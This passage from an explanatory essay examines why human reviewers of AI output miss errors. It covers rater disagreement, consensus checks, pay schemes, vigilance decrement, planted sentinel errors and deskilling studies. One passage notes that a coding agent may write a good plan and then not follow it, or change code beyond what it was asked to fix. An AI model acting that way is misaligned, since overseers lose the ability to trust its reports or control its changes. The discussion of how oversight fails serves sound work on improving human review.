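When reviewers disagree, a company can take a majority vote, but Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* what it might lose by doing so. They studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. For each person, they built a simple model of which features of a conversation led to an "unsafe" rating, then compared it with a model of safety experts' ratings.

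Some people had mistakenly rated the user's harmful message instead of the chatbot's reply. The remedy is to explain the task better. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or asked friendly questions about a harmful topic. The experts had marked such replies as safe, but the policy didn't make clear whether changing the subject was enough, and Oesterling and colleagues think the dissenters had a point. In these cases, the company should clarify the policy.

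In other cases, people seemed to want different things from a chatbot. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Training can't settle which group is right, so the company has to decide whose view to follow. Oesterling and colleagues inferred all these reasons from patterns in the ratings and didn't ask the raters, so some could be wrong.

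Disagreement can also be a sign of bad working conditions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, lists fatigue, order effects, unclear guidelines and very fine rating scales among its causes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides better evidence that the texts themselves often cause disagreement. In the less reliable of the studies it examines, agreement between AI models and a human annotator fell from about 0.81 to 0.65 on texts on which two other humans had disagreed. Human fatigue can't explain why AI models struggled with the same texts. But people and models can both struggle with a hard question that has a right answer, so a company can't tell from a split vote whether to rewrite its instructions or call an expert.

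Sometimes the minority knows something that the others don't. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes a project on tweets by young people involved with gangs in Chicago. Chicagoans with ties to the community labelled the tweets very differently from trained graduate students in social work. But knowledge can also mislead. In another study the paper cites, medical experts were more likely than laypeople to say that a text stated a medical fact when it didn't, because they already knew the fact was true.

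Averaging can hide strong disagreement between reviewers. If five reviewers each give an answer 3 out of 5, the average is 3. The average is also 3 if two give it 1, one gives it 3 and two give it 5. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends releasing each reviewer's ratings so that developers can see the difference. This costs almost nothing, because the company has already paid for the ratings.

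### How a quality check can remove the better reviewer

Suppose a company scores reviewers by how often they agree with the consensus on 100 AI answers, and gives no more work to anyone below 95%. The consensus is right about 92 answers and wrong about eight, which contain dangerous advice that most reviewers overlooked. An agreeable reviewer makes careless mistakes on two of the 92 but follows the consensus on the rest, including the eight dangerous answers, and scores 98%. A more careful reviewer makes the same two mistakes but rejects the eight dangerous answers, so scores 90% and gets no more work.

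The agreeable reviewer scores 98% and the careful one 90%, although the careful reviewer judged 98 answers correctly and the agreeable one only 90. The company therefore keeps the reviewer who approved all the dangerous answers and drops the one who caught them.

More generally, if the consensus is wrong about a share e of the items and reviewers can only approve or reject, a perfect reviewer agrees with it on 1 − e of them. With a threshold of t, the company therefore drops perfect reviewers whenever

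e > 1 − t.

At a threshold of 95%, this happens once the consensus is wrong more than 5% of the time. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a threshold of 97%, which lowers that limit to 3%. The company may not notice, because the remaining reviewers agree more often after the dissenters leave, so quality appears to improve. Gold questions, which are items with preset answers that companies use to test reviewers, have the same weakness if some of those answers are wrong.

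Agreement scores are sometimes useful. If the consensus is wrong about 1% of items and careless reviewers are wrong about 15%, a 95% threshold removes the careless reviewers and keeps the good ones. According to Buyl and colleagues, OpenAI chose its contractors for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. This probably screened out many people who hadn't read the instructions.

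But workers have little protection when the score is wrong. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers said they had done work that was rejected or unpaid. Workers often blamed unclear instructions. On some platforms, a client can block a worker who offers feedback, and many workers respond by trying to guess what the client thinks. We don't know how many of the workers whose work was rejected had used good judgement, but a worker who has been blocked for raising a problem has an obvious reason not to raise another.

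The company in the example could fix its check by asking an expert to look at only the ten answers on which the careful reviewer disagreed with the answer key. The expert would uphold eight of the objections, and the company would correct the key. The careful reviewer's score would rise to 98% and the agreeable reviewer's would fall to 90%.

### Clear rules with paid escalation

The natural compromise is to write clear rules for common cases and pay reviewers to escalate the doubtful ones. Suppose the rules cover 900 of 1,000 answers. Reviewers judge 95% of those correctly but only half of the other 100, for a total of 905. If they send all 100 uncovered answers to specialists who are right 90% of the time, the total rises to 945. At $10 per escalated answer, the company pays $1,000 for 40 more correct judgements, or $25 each, which is worth paying for answers about drug doses but not for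 restaurant recommendations.

The benefit shrinks if reviewers don't notice that the rules fail to cover a case. If they recognise only 40 of the 100 such cases, the total is 921. Reviewers therefore still need some expertise to know when to escalate. One who knows no chemistry may see nothing alarming in a toxic mixture. Reviewers' confidence is a partial guide, as it was for the debate judges, but it misled the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers.

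A company can also look for doubtful cases without relying on people to notice them. For *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), He, Zhou and colleagues worked with experts who were classifying what tutors say to students. Two experts had spent six months developing a codebook, a document that defines each label and explains when to use it. The researchers had six AI models apply the earliest version to 6,595 remarks and picked out cases where the models strongly disagreed. Experts labelled some of these cases and explained their reasons, and an AI model used the explanations to revise the codebook.

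AI models using the revised codebook matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the codebook that had taken six months. When experts only answered general questions about the disputed points, without seeing the remarks themselves, the best result was 60.5%. A few hours of expert attention to the right cases therefore improved the rules more than months of ordinary revision, and seeing real examples seems to have helped. However, about a third of the labels were still wrong, and human reviewers may not respond to a revised codebook in the same way as AI models.

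He and colleagues mention similar earlier systems that used human workers. One passed workers' reports of ambiguity to the client for clarification, and another improved accuracy by having workers argue about contested items. In such a system, one objection could send a dangerous answer to a specialist even if everyone else had approved it.

Paying reviewers per item can easily ruin the arrangement, because a reviewer who spends ten minutes explaining why an answer doesn't fit the rules loses income. If escalating pays as much as judging and takes less time, reviewers will escalate too much. It would be better to pay for the time an escalation takes, leave the item out of the reviewer's accuracy score, and check now and then whether the specialists agree that the case was unclear. Leaving escalated items out of the score would also give reviewers less reason to skip hard items to protect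 their scores, as some annotators in India did.

Somebody must also have the authority to change the rules. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Discipline and Label* that annotators seldom get a chance to question the labels they have to apply. The annotator who questioned the separate labels for dry grass and gravel did reach someone, but nothing changed. A reviewer who has that experience twice will probably stop escalating, even if the company pays for escalations.

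No published experiment seems to have tested paid escalation on people who review AI answers. A company could run one by planting errors that its rules don't cover and randomly choosing which reviewers get paid to escalate. It should count the errors that get past both the reviewers and the specialists.

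## Attention: piece rates, time limits and rare errors

A reviewer who knows the subject and is free to object will still miss an error if they don't pay enough attention to it. Suppose an AI system writes 600-word summaries of patients' histories, and one summary gives the wrong dose of a drug. One reviewer skims it because careful reading earns nothing extra. Another reads carefully but runs out of time before reaching the dose. A third has plenty of time and good reason to be careful, but has just read 200 correct summaries and no longer expects to find an error.

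All the reviewers approve the summary, so the company can't tell from the missed error why they missed it. A bonus might help the reviewer who skimmed, but not the one who ran out of time. The deskilling argument holds only if pay and time limits cause at least some of the missed errors. A company can change pay and time limits to improve the job, but a good AI system will make few errors whoever checks its work.

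### Does better pay make people more careful?

Early experiments suggested that higher pay doesn't improve the quality of people's work. In 2009, Mason and Watts offered workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk different amounts for the same task. Workers who were paid more did more tasks, but they didn't do them any better. They also thought the work was worth more, and Mason and Watts suspected that this anchoring effect left them no more motivated than the others.

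Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that the effect of bonuses depends on the task. They had 1,000 people proofread articles into which they had inserted 20 spelling mistakes, a fairly good small-scale version of error-checking. Everyone was offered 50 cents. Some people could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and some got the extra dollar however they performed. Both groups found about 1.3 more mistakes than people who got only the 50 cents, an increase of six or seven percentage points in the detection rate. Total pay averaged 97 cents per person with the conditional bonus, compared with $1.50 when the bonus was guaranteed.

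Ho and colleagues think an unconditional dollar helped because clients on Mechanical Turk can reject work and refuse to pay for it, so workers with more money at stake try harder to avoid rejection. When the researchers promised to pay anyone who found at least one mistake, people with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes.

A bonus of five cents had almost no effect, while each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more mistakes found. People who had to find 25% of the mistakes found by others to earn the bonus did much better than people who had to find five, even though 25% of the 20 mistakes is also five. They didn't know how many mistakes there were and may have aimed higher to be safe. A company that tells its reviewers to find at least five errors may therefore get little more than five.

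Bonuses also helped people spot differences between pictures, but they had no clear effect on how well people read handwriting or transcribed speech. The handwriting was easy, and people got 95% of the words right without a bonus. The speech was hard because the speakers had strong accents. People got only 75% of the words right, and those who spent longer did no better.

Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses help on tasks where more effort produces better work. They suggest that clients first run a small trial to see whether people who take longer do better. By this test, a bonus should help reviewers find two dates that contradict each other, but it won't help someone who knows no mathematics find the gap in a proof. Their conclusion also fits the experiment on wheelchair access, where a bonus added much less than clear rules did.

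The evidence on bonus size is less clear. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a bonus by itself affected neither quality nor effort, but both rose when the bonus increased between two tasks and fell when it decreased. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus in that study was four times the base pay, so workers may already have been trying as hard as they could.

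### Piece rates and hourly pay

Piece rates reward people for finishing quickly. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared them with pay for time. The task came from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers search charts of a star's brightness for the small dips that occur when a planet passes in front of it. The researchers added simulated planets to some charts, so they knew what people should find. They randomly assigned 356 workers to one of three kinds of pay, set at levels meant to yield similar hourly earnings.

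| Pay | Seconds per chart | Share of dips found | Share of marks that were correct | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents per chart | 21 | 45.4% | 66.0% | $5.58 |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 49.7% | 71.3% | $4.80 |
| 1.97 cents per mark | 28 | 48.5% | 63.5% | $4.80 |

People on the piece rate worked fastest and found the fewest planets, and they did especially badly on the hardest charts. This supports the deskilling argument, but the overall difference is small. Workers on time pay spent 62% longer on each chart and found only about four percentage points more of the dips. Each chart cost about 4.6 cents under time pay and 3.3 cents under the piece rate, so a company might reasonably prefer the piece rate for low-stakes work such as restaurant recommendations.

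People paid for each mark marked more planets, including many that didn't exist. A company that pays reviewers for every error they report should therefore expect more false alarms, unless it pays only for confirmed errors.

Workers cared about more than how much money they made. When Mao and colleagues asked why they had stopped, workers most often said they were worried about the quality of their work. Some feared it would be rejected, and others didn't want to give the researchers bad data.

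Mason and Watts found that a quota, which pays only for a completed batch of tasks, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. Mao and colleagues also cite a study of Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. Its productivity rose by 44% when it switched from hourly wages to piece rates, but it also had a policy that discouraged sloppy work. Sloppy work is harder to discourage in AI review, because a driver will notice a leaking windscreen but a missed error may never be found.

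People paid by the hour may not be able to take their time either. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), outsourcing firms that pay by the hour may still impose productivity quotas, as the Indian annotation centres did with their hourly targets.

High piece rates may even backfire. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) reports survey responses from 148 Mechanical Turk workers. Most said bonuses would make them try harder, and about half said the same of higher pay. But one worker said that extremely high rates make people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. This is only one person's remark, but it makes sense when workers share a pool of tasks. A company could avoid the problem by reserving a fixed number of items for each reviewer.

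### Does it help to know what the work is for?

Splitting error correction into small tasks often hides the purpose of the work. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested whether knowing the purpose matters by hiring 2,471 people in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images. They told one group that it was helping researchers identify tumour cells, and thanked them. They told a second group only to mark "objects of interest". They gave a third group the same instructions but said they would discard the work.

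Knowing the purpose made people do more work. Of those who knew about the tumours, 81% labelled at least one image, compared with 76% of those given no explanation. The shares who labelled five or more were 46% and 37%. Knowing the purpose had no significant effect on how accurately people marked the cells, but accuracy fell by about seven percentage points among those who expected the researchers to discard their work.

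So a reviewer who doesn't know what an answer is for may check it as carefully as one who does, at least if the task is as simple as marking cells. Believing that nobody will use the result seems to be worse. An annotator who reports a bad guideline and sees nothing change has some reason to believe this, whatever the company says about the project's importance.

Chandler and Kapelner also found that accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on images that people labelled after their first ten. Boredom may explain this, or people who rushed may have been more likely to label more than ten images.

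### Too little time

A time limit can cap the share of errors a reviewer catches, however large the bonus for catching them. A reviewer who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read a 600-word summary. With only two minutes, they won't reach the last 120 words, so they can catch at most 80% of errors if errors are equally likely to appear anywhere. If they skim the whole summary instead, they risk missing errors throughout.

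It's harder to say how much extra time helps in practice. In the proofreading experiment, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found. *Much Ado About Time* (Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) found a much looser connection when people labelled actions in short videos, with a correlation of only 0.23 between the time a worker took and the share of actions they found (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Neither result shows what a time limit does, because slow workers may be careful or confused. A company would have to assign different limits at random to find out.

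Sigurdsson and colleagues tested something close to fragmentation. They asked people which of 157 activities appeared in each video, and compared asking one question per viewing with asking up to 52 at once. People found 76.7% of the activities in 3.8 minutes of work per video when asked the questions together, and 66.7% in 7.1 minutes when asked one at a time. A person with 52 questions to answer is more likely to overlook something, but the method is fast enough for several people to label the same video.

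Splitting the work was inefficient because workers spent about 14 seconds watching a video at double speed and only about one second answering a question. A company would have the same problem if ten reviewers each read the same contract for one type of error. It would pay for ten readings to get the checks that normally take one. Splitting costs much less when each reviewer needs to see only a small part of the material, such as two invoice numbers.

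Companies can't guarantee attention by making people slow down. Workers told Huang and colleagues that when a task has a minimum response time, they often do other things until it has passed.

### Reviewers who use AI to do the work

A worker in a hurry can also pass the task to a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier they built to recognise AI-written text, they estimated that workers had used language models for 33–46% of the summaries.

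The figure comes from a writing task and dates from 2023, so it's a poor guide to how many reviewers use AI today. Chatbots have become far more capable since then, which makes them more tempting to use. Their use is also harder to detect in rating work, because a reviewer who copies a chatbot's choice between two answers leaves no text to analyse.

A reviewer who uses AI might well catch more errors than one who skims. The danger is that the company believes it has an independent human check when one AI system is checking another, or itself. If a model wrongly labels two drugs as safe together, a reviewer who asks the same model will probably get the same wrong answer. A company would do better to allow AI use openly and record it. To get honest answers about past use, it could promise to pay reviewers whether or not they admit to using AI, as researchers did with workers in *Prevalence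 and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023).

### Why people miss rare errors

Even motivated people with enough time find it hard to watch for something that hardly ever happens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in Britain during the Second World War, when radar operators were missing signals on long watches. In an experiment published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face one small step per second. Twelve times every half-hour it jumped twice as far, and they had to press a key when they noticed. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter afterwards. Psychologists call this drop in performance over time the vigilance decrement.

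Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, so anyone who looked away missed them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with a mammogram, which stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An AI-written report also remains available to its reviewer, but someone watching a software agent work in real time is closer to the position of Mackworth's volunteers.

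In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people also miss rare things that stay in view. Their volunteers searched simulated baggage scans and missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This low-prevalence effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

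This is partly because people give up sooner when they don't expect to find anything. They may also demand more evidence before they call something a target. That can be sensible when targets are rare, but someone who stops looking early never sees the evidence.

Researchers have had trouble reducing the effect. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and telling people whether they had answered correctly. This also increased false alarms. Other researchers used eye tracking to show people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at yet, but that didn't help.

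In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) instead spread the extra targets through the work. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that each contained a T, and pointed it out after each answer, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

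The extra targets helped mainly when they resembled the real ones. In a later experiment, students searched for both T and O, and improved more on whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes without making them look at more of the display. If the same is true of reading, a company that plants wrong drug doses will make its reviewers better at noticing wrong doses, but not necessarily at noticing invented citations.

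Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which adds fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Many countries require it, and in the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training. Planting targets isn't always the best use of money, though. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening improved sensitivity no more than having two people read each scan.

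Motivation and rewards reduce the effect but don't remove it. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people got better at finding rare targets that earned larger rewards, but a target's frequency mattered more than its reward. *Errors in visual search* reports that misses of clearly visible targets were almost random, and suggests that people may be able to reduce them only by spending more time and attention.

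These experiments used letters, luggage and medical scans, so the numbers don't carry over to somebody reading an AI's legal advice. But the experiments are evidence against blaming every missed error on poor working conditions. A well-paid reviewer with a generous deadline would probably still miss a larger share of errors if they appeared in one item in 1,000 than if they appeared in one in ten.

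### Why better AI makes checking more expensive

The financial reason to look for errors also weakens when they are rare. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that motivating people to check AI costs more as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A company might therefore use no human review and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI system because it keeps people alert.

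An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gives similar evidence. He asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications. According to Ethan Mollick's account, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows mathematically how this could happen if people overestimate the AI and cut back their own effort too much.

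Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, work out how the cost of motivating reviewers depends on the AI's error rate. In their model, the AI gets an item wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses a level of effort e between 0 and 1, which has a personal cost c(e), and catches an error with probability q(e). The final answer is therefore correct with probability

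1 − p × (1 − q(e)).

Suppose that q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, measured in dollars. A reviewer who makes half the maximum effort catches half the errors, at a personal cost of 12.5 cents per item. If the employer pays a reward R for each correct answer, the reviewer's expected gain is

R × (1 − p + p × e) − e²/2.

As effort increases, the expected reward rises at the rate R × p and the cost rises at the rate e. The reviewer therefore does best at e = R × p, as long as this is no more than 1. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must pay $5 per correct answer if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and $50 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

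These amounts are far out of proportion to the reviewer's cost of 12.5 cents because nearly all the money pays for answers that the AI got right anyway. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it collects $50 on 99 items out of 100.

Yin and colleagues prove that this holds beyond the example. If pay depends linearly on the number of correct answers and reviewers are indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Other rules, such as a large bonus for near-perfect accuracy, might cost less. But under any rule that depends only on accuracy, the payment must still grow without limit as errors become rarer, and for reviewers indifferent to risk it must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p). When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, 1/p becomes ten times as large, while log(1/p) only doubles.

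Ordinary gold questions don't solve the problem. If the AI also gets 99% of them right, a reviewer who copies its answers will too.

### Paying people to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks, which are gold questions in which the AI's suggestion is deliberately wrong. The employer pays a bonus b for each one the reviewer corrects. If a share ρ of all items are sentinels, the reviewer's expected gain, apart from any fixed pay, is

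ρ × b × e − e²/2,

and the best effort is e = ρ × b. With 5% sentinels and a $10 bonus, that is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the same bonus works whether the AI is wrong 10% or 1% of the time. The reviewer catches half of the sentinels, so the bonuses cost an average of 25 cents per item. Paying for correct answers would cost nearly $50 per item at the lower error rate.

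Even with sentinels, each real error costs more to catch as AI improves. At an error rate of 10%, 1,000 ordinary items contain about 100 errors, and the reviewer catches 50. Bonuses of about $250 then come to $5 per real error caught. At 1%, the reviewer catches only five, so the same bonuses come to $50 per error.

An employer could also pay a bounty for each error that a reviewer corrects. The theorems don't rule this out, because the payment depends on whether the AI was wrong and not just on whether the final answer is right. At an error rate of 1%, a $50 bounty also produces an effort of 0.5 and costs an average of 25 cents per item. But the employer must check that each correction is genuine, and a reviewer would earn the bounty only once in 200 items on average. Reviewers who dislike risk might not bother. The employer also learns nothing from bounties about the errors that reviewers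 missed, while sentinels measure the detection rate directly.

The model assumes that reviewers know how common sentinels are, understand how effort affects their chances of catching one, and choose the level of effort that pays best. Most importantly, it assumes that they can't tell sentinels from ordinary items. Suppose reviewers can recognise 80% of the sentinels at a glance, perhaps because whoever planted the errors always changed a number. They will correct all of these and collect the bonus. The sentinels they can't recognise make up only about 1% of the remaining items, so the effort that pays best on those items falls to about 0.1.

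They would then catch about 10% of real errors instead of 50%. But they would catch about 82% of the sentinels, so the company would think its reviewers had improved.

Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make sentinels hard to recognise. The employer can alter the AI's output to create natural-looking mistakes, or reuse real mistakes that people have corrected before. Real mistakes are more convincing, but the supply is limited, and a new model may make different ones. Becker's experiments suggest another reason to keep the collection up to date, because planted targets helped people find similar ones. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the employer must remove it before it reaches a patient or customer.

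Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data and reported large savings, but the reviewers were simulated and behaved as the model assumes. Real people may enjoy finding errors, resent the traps or misjudge how often they occur. Workers told Huang and colleagues that bonuses motivate them only if they trust the client to pay.

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) argues that AI can lead employers to stop asking for careful work even when it is worth more than it costs. Suppose careful work always produces a good result, worth $100 to the employer, and costs the worker $10 in effort. Passable work costs the worker $6 and produces a good result 80% of the time. The employer can't see effort, so it pays a wage w only for good results. The worker will be careful only if w − 10 is at least 0.8w − 6, which requires a wage of $20 and leaves the employer $80. If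 the employer accepted passable work and paid just enough to cover the $6 of effort, it would keep $74 on average, so it asks for careful work and pays the $20.

Now suppose AI cuts the worker's effort cost to $9 for careful work and $3 for passable work. Because passable work has become so easy, the employer would have to raise the wage to $30 to get careful work. It would then keep $70 from careful work but $77 from passable work, so it switches to passable work. The worker's gain over the effort cost falls from $10 to nothing, and the employer's profit falls from $80 to $77. Both are worse off, even though AI has made both kinds of work easier.

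Fahn and colleagues call the result a modern form of deskilling and cite Braverman. If they are right, the AI itself can cause both poor jobs and poor attention, so finding the two together wouldn't prove that the jobs had made people careless. This possibility is theoretical, and they don't test it on reviewers.

### Well-paid developers who take shortcuts

The experienced programmers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues often reviewed carelessly despite being well paid, which suggests that low pay isn't the main cause of careless review. Besides relying on tests, they treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One looked at the plan and the result, and didn't care what happened in between. Others skimmed summaries or function names for anything that looked wrong.

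These shortcuts can be sensible, because a developer who spends an hour improving the tests may catch more errors than one who spends it reading code. But an agent can write a good plan and then not follow it, and tests catch only the problems somebody thought to test for.

The developers were also short of time, for reasons unrelated to piece rates. Agents produce a lot of code, and people find it harder to understand code they didn't write. When a developer asks an agent to fix one mistake, the agent may also change other parts of the program, so the developer has to review everything again.

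How carefully the developers checked depended on what they would use the code for. One read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes made only for demonstrations. Neither earned a bonus for finding errors. A salaried developer earns the same for reading the code as for glancing at it, so in the terms of Yin and colleagues' model, a high salary can come with almost no reward for effort. A modestly paid reviewer with a well-designed bonus may have a stronger reason to check carefully. Reviewers' effort probably depends more on what they gain by catching an error, or lose by missing it, than on their general level of pay.

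Rare errors are a further problem with Claude Code's requests for permission, nearly all of which users approve. Higher pay wouldn't change how rare dangerous commands are, but asking for permission less often might help. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter automatically approves 90% of the harmless ones, about one in 100 of the remaining requests will be dangerous. The user then has fewer decisions to make and more reason to take each one seriously, but nobody will see a dangerous command that the filter lets through.

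Sometimes the developers lacked knowledge rather than attention. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". A bonus might have persuaded this developer to reread it, but it wouldn't have taught them what to look for.

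## Expertise: whether checking AI output wears away the skill to check it

The developer who approved the Go code had never learned the language well enough to judge the code. Reviewers who do know their subject risk forgetting it while an AI system does the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When a machine takes over most of a job, the person supervising the machine gets less practice but still has to step in when it fails, which tends to happen in the hardest cases.

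Suppose an insurance clerk used to assess 40 claims a day, and an AI system now handles 39 of them and passes on the strangest one. The clerk then assesses about 250 difficult claims a year instead of 10,000 claims of all kinds, and no longer sees the ordinary ones that made the strange ones stand out. Mitchell and colleagues think people who oversee AI agents gradually lose both their skills and their sense of what the system is doing in the same way.

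A reviewer's position differs somewhat from the clerk's, though, because someone who checks all 40 of the AI's decisions still sees 40 claims a day. The reviewer may lose no skill if checking a decision exercises the same knowledge as making one, but otherwise could be as out of practice after a year as the clerk.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports an American survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Tests of skill are better evidence than such worries, because people can worry about losing a skill they still have or lose one without noticing.

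### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The system turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

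Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This figure, the adenoma detection rate, is the share of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma, not the share of adenomas they find. It can therefore fall because doctors miss more adenomas or because their patients have fewer. The patients may well have changed. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which left the clinics free to take more people from their waiting lists. The study included 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained, but they didn't know why 37% of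 the patients had come. The doctors may also have hurried because they had more patients, and the study had no record of how long they spent looking.

The two clinics with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, including one of 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That might explain why rates fell most at these two clinics, but it's a weaker explanation of why they fell at all four.

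The results with AI are also puzzling. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than the 28.4% they had found alone a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the rate by about eight percentage points. If neither the patients nor the doctors had changed, we would expect the rate with AI to be well above 28.4%. Patients with fewer adenomas would explain the low rates both with and without AI, and so would doctors who had become careless whether or not they were using it.

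Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. That would be a loss of attention, which can happen quickly. When they consider whether another trend over time could explain the result, they argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. This is plausible, but it also counts against the idea that the doctors forgot how to find adenomas in that time.

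Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, reports that other researchers have disputed in print that AI caused the fall. The study now carries a correction that restores a variable missing from the analysis. Whether it holds up matters a lot, because the review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians who use AI get worse at working without it and found no other study.

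*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a different result from Norway. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages, without AI, with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

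| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers accounted for differences between individual doctors, the inexperienced group did about as well after they stopped having AI as before they got it. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage.

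This is good news, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage. For the inexperienced group, that stage came about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm from AI. The researchers counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so they wouldn't have noticed if doctors had started to miss smaller ones.

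Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. A doctor who usually has AI help may search less carefully on days without it, then search carefully again once that help is no longer expected.

For oversight, a temporary effect may be as bad as a permanent one, because reviewers need their skill while the AI is in use. Neither comparison counts the polyps that the doctor found but the AI missed, which is what we'd most like to know about a reviewer.

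### People who learn with AI

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill. They randomly assigned programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library, a collection of ready-made code, with or without an AI assistant. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) reports that the programmers with AI were not significantly more productive and scored 17% lower on a later test of how well they understood the library and could read and debug code. People who review AI-written code mostly read and debug it.

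Shen and Tamkin assigned people at random, so they had stronger evidence than Budzyń and colleagues that AI caused the effect they found. But their programmers were new to the library, so the study tested whether AI hinders learning a skill, not whether it wears away an existing one. How people used the assistant also seems to have mattered. Those who asked it conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions by hand still learned, while those who handed over the work did not. However, the more curious programmers may have asked more questions and might have learned more anyway, so a company may not get the same benefit by telling everyone to ask questions.

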